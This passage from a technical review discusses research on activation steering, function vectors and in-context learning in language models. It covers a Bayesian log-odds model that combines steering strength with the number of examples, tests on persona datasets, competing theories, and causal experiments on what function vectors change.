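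If a prompt contained N examples that all fit c, and each counted equally, the evidence would be γN. Earlier studies found that language models gain less from each additional example, roughly following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α), which gives γN^(1−α).

For steering, they assume the linear representation hypothesis. The hidden state h is then a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and a linear classifier can read the log odds of c from it:

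log o = w · h + constant

Here w is parallel to the concept's direction d. Adding m·d to the state raises the log odds by m(w · d), or a·m for short. The increase is the same for every prompt, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior. Putting the parts together gives

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the steering strength, and a is the change in log odds per unit of strength.
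- b is the log odds with no steering and no examples.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they provide.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose their force.

(An earlier equation in the paper has signs that don't match this final form.)

The model becomes more likely to follow c than c′ when log o passes zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

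With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are m − 4 + √N and the crossover is at N = (4 − m)². That is 16 examples without steering, 9 with steering at m = 1, and 4 at m = 2. Steering against the concept at m = −1 raises it to 25.

The effects of the two interventions add up in log odds but not in probability. With no examples, steering at m = 2 raises the probability of c from 1.8% to 11.9%. With nine examples, the same steering raises it from 26.9% to 73.1%. Near the crossover, a small change in the prompt or the steering strength can therefore change the model's behaviour greatly.

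### Tests on personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's dataset has 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would have no effect on average.

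They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and computed the steering vectors by contrastive activation addition. For each dataset, they measured the probability of the persona's answer at 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random prompts each time. They fitted a, b, γ and α to most of the strengths and predicted the results for the rest. The table gives the correlation between those predictions and the models' behaviour:

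| Model and task | All held-out results | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | n/a |
| Traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | n/a |
| Sentiment labels with their meanings switched | 0.96 | n/a |

Four numbers summarise 725 averages closely, which is impressive. But 21 of the 29 strengths are spaced only 0.1 apart, between −1 and 1, so most predictions had close neighbours in the fitted data. The probability is also easy to predict when there are many examples, because it stays near 100%. The crossover points are a harder test because they fall where behaviour changes fastest.

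In the theory, steering counts as a change in the prior because it is supposed to add the same amount to the log odds for every prompt. Averages over 100 prompts don't show whether it does, since they can fit the formula even if steering has a large effect on some prompts and almost none on others.

The formula also fails at large strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, it held for strengths up to about 3 in either direction for the first three personas and up to about 1.5 for the other two. The formula predicts that the probability of the persona's answer should keep rising, but beyond some point it moved back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes the state out of the region where the model represents belief linearly. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

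### Function vectors and vectors from many examples

Bigelow and colleagues used only contrastive activation addition, so their results don't show whether the formula applies to function vectors. The formula would need at least one change, because they treated the probability of the answer as the probability of the concept. That works for a yes-or-no question about a persona, where adopting the persona almost settles the answer. But given "fast, ?", a model could be certain that the task is antonyms and still fail to produce "slow". A test on function vectors would have to separate recognising the task from being able to do it. It would then vary the vector's strength and the number of demonstrations together, and check whether their effects add up in log odds.

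Bigelow and colleagues usually computed a steering vector from single questions followed by "Yes" or "No". In a side experiment closer to the work on in-context learning, they put up to 128 examples before the question. If examples and steering move the model along the same direction, the vectors computed with examples should point the same way as the usual one and perhaps work better.

The direction changed abruptly as soon as the prompt contained one example, and the vectors became much longer. When the researchers rescaled all the vectors to the same length, those from prompts with examples steered less strongly than the ordinary vector, although their effect grew slightly with the number of examples.

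Bigelow and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive and don't explain it. One possible reason is that when both prompts in a pair contain the same examples, subtracting one from the other removes much of what the examples contribute. Function vectors avoid this because they involve no subtraction. The experiment covered only the psychopathy dataset and Llama 3.1 8B, but it is a reason to doubt that examples and steering act along a single direction.

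### Other theories that cover both kinds of vector

A second theory connects beliefs to task vectors directly. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where each die counts as a task. They define the task vector θₖ as the average hidden state after a long sequence from task k, minus the average over all tasks. Earlier in a sequence, when the task is still uncertain, the state is approximately

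h ≈ μ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average state and ν depends on the current token. The weights βₖ add up to 1 and approximate the probability of each task given the sequence so far. Yan and colleagues report a similar pattern in a full-sized language model on Bigelow and colleagues' personas. If that holds generally, a persona is represented much like any other task.

The two theories differ on what the hidden state represents. In Yan and colleagues' equation, a concept's weight is a probability, whereas for Bigelow and colleagues, the position along the concept's direction gives the log odds. The steps from 50% to 70% and from 70% to 90% are equal in probability, but the first raises the log odds by 0.85 and the second by 1.35. Both descriptions could be accurate in different layers, since later layers can convert one quantity into the other, or both could be approximations that work best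 near 50%.

Yan and colleagues also tested their models on tasks that were not in the training data. The models could often still learn these tasks from the sequence, but the relevant information lay in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. A belief about known concepts therefore can't account for everything a model learns from its prompt.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from the arithmetic of a transformer layer. An earlier proof by some of the same researchers shows that one can delete an instruction from the prompt and reproduce its effect on a layer exactly by changing that layer's weights and bias (a fixed vector that the layer adds). The change has to be different for each token. For token i, the change in the bias is

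δᵢ = A(with the instruction) − A(without it)

where A is the output of attention. If one vector has to serve for all tokens, the average of the δᵢ has the smallest squared error. Mazzawi and colleagues present this as the reason why averaging activation differences works in steering.

The argument also applies to pairs of opposite instructions. Subtracting the average for one from the average for the other cancels the "without" terms and leaves the difference between the two instructions, as in activation addition. The argument covers the mean differences in *Steerable but Not Decodable* too, but not Todd and colleagues' function vectors.

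The smallest error in the activations is no guarantee of the right output, though, as Woo and colleagues' fixed average vectors showed. Mazzawi and colleagues' own method did better in Gemma 3 1B, at least on some tasks:

| Task | With the instruction | Without it, after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| French to English, accuracy | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital, accuracy | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Rewriting toxic comments, toxicity of the result | 6.7% | 6.2% |

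These results come from changing weight matrices as well as adding vectors, so they don't show how much a vector could do alone. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a similar notation for fine-tuning and steering, in which fine-tuning can change both a layer's weights and its bias, while steering changes only the bias. The notation makes the methods easier to compare, but it doesn't explain what a particular vector represents.

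Other researchers have studied when steering can imitate a prompt exactly. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that in a single attention head, changing the state of one existing token can have the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The proof requires a condition on the head's weights, and the necessary vector depends on which token is attending. Longer prompts are generally harder to match, and the proof doesn't cover a whole model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) builds on the same dependence on the token and treats prompting as steering with a different strength at each token.

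Zhu and Zhu also found that steering only the last token of the prompt, where function vectors are normally added, often kept much of the effect of steering every generated token. Function vectors and steering vectors may therefore differ less in where they need to be added than standard practice suggests.

### Why equal behaviour does not imply an equal mechanism

One equation can describe how prompting and steering affect behaviour even if they work through different mechanisms. Two unrelated causes can each shift the log odds by a fixed amount, just as two drugs can lower blood pressure in different ways and still have additive effects. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from the model's internals or from its responses to new conditions.

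*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to new evidence by asking them to predict a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal observer predicts heads with probability 0.5 after seeing either one head in two tosses or twenty heads in forty. The prediction is firmer after forty tosses, so one more head raises it only to 0.51, compared with 0.60 after two tosses.

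The researchers made a steering vector from the difference between records of coin tosses with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. In two models with 8 billion weights, steering produced the same prediction as a real record of tosses, but sixteen new tosses undid its effect. A neutral passage of similar length did not, so the reversal came from the new evidence, not the extra text. In a third model, which uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, the effect of steering persisted after the new tosses.

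This doesn't refute the idea that steering changes a prior, because a weak prior would also give way quickly. But Bigelow and colleagues' formula has no separate quantity for how firmly the model holds a belief. The problem also arises with prompting alone, since two prompts with the same information can lead to different beliefs. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses had the same effect as 20 to 53 new tosses, while a summary of that record had the same effect as 9 to 151.

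Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object to the belief theory more directly in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They prove that, under mild assumptions, almost no steered state exactly equals one that a prompt could produce. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they reach only separate points in activation space, and adding a vector almost always puts the state between those points.

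The proof is weak evidence against the theory, because exact equality is too strict a test. Mishra and colleagues rely on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same state either, and that does not show that two wordings of one question work by different mechanisms. Their experiment is more relevant. As they added demonstrations of the steered behaviour to the prompt, the model's states moved further from the steered states, even when its behaviour became more similar. However, demonstrations also change the state in ways unrelated to the behaviour, such as through their topics and format, so it would be better to measure movement along the steering direction alone.

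### What function vector steering changes

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) directly tested whether function vectors write a value that the model then uses, or change the output by another route.

The researchers first built a case where the answer was clear. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one written state and left the text alone. If the model used the edited value, the result of the next move should follow from that value under the rules. This happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed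 to match.

Shih and colleagues then built a vector for the same task from the outputs of five attention heads, subtracting the average output for one value of the bit from the average for the other. The vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases under the first set of rules. Only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the successful edit had used, so they conclude that it does not write directly to the same subspace.

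The vector may still work partly through its component along the edit. The vector was 2.19 times as long as the edit, and the typical cosine between them was 0.254, so this component was about 0.56 times as long as the edit. That might be enough to flip the bit in many cases. Testing the vector with this component removed would show whether the rest of it matters.

The second part of the study tested ordinary word tasks, with past tenses in Qwen 2.5 7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B. Shih and colleagues started from prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much each intervention shifted the model towards the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the gain from patching in the last token's states from a correctly labelled prompt at every remaining layer.

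| Intervention on the shuffled-label prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state, patched at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
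| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural difference" is the difference between the model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts at the intervention layer. The function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to the natural length, it had almost no effect. So the vector did not work by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the right one, whereas in Llama only the right vector had a clear effect.

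Two choices in the setup make the contrast larger. Shih and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, while Todd and colleagues added theirs at strength 1. At that strength, the vectors would have been about five times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and three times as long in Llama.

The choice of layer matters more. The researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied them sit in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. In a normal run, those heads have not yet produced their output by layer 7 or 8, so it is not surprising that patching the correct prompt's state there does almost nothing. Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer to patch, and patching that single layer worked well. The result therefore shows that function vectors act earlier than the model's own task signal and can be much stronger, but the model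 may still have a usable task state at a later layer.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model converts an added function vector into another lasting representation of the task. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted it, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases the effect disappeared, unless they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama. The later layers apparently keep using the added vector itself for much of the forward pass.

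Finally, they assigned the right and wrong answers to two arbitrary labels and then switched the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but part of the vectors' effect stayed with the same label whether it marked the right or the wrong answer. The vectors therefore don't simply steer the model toward the correct answer.
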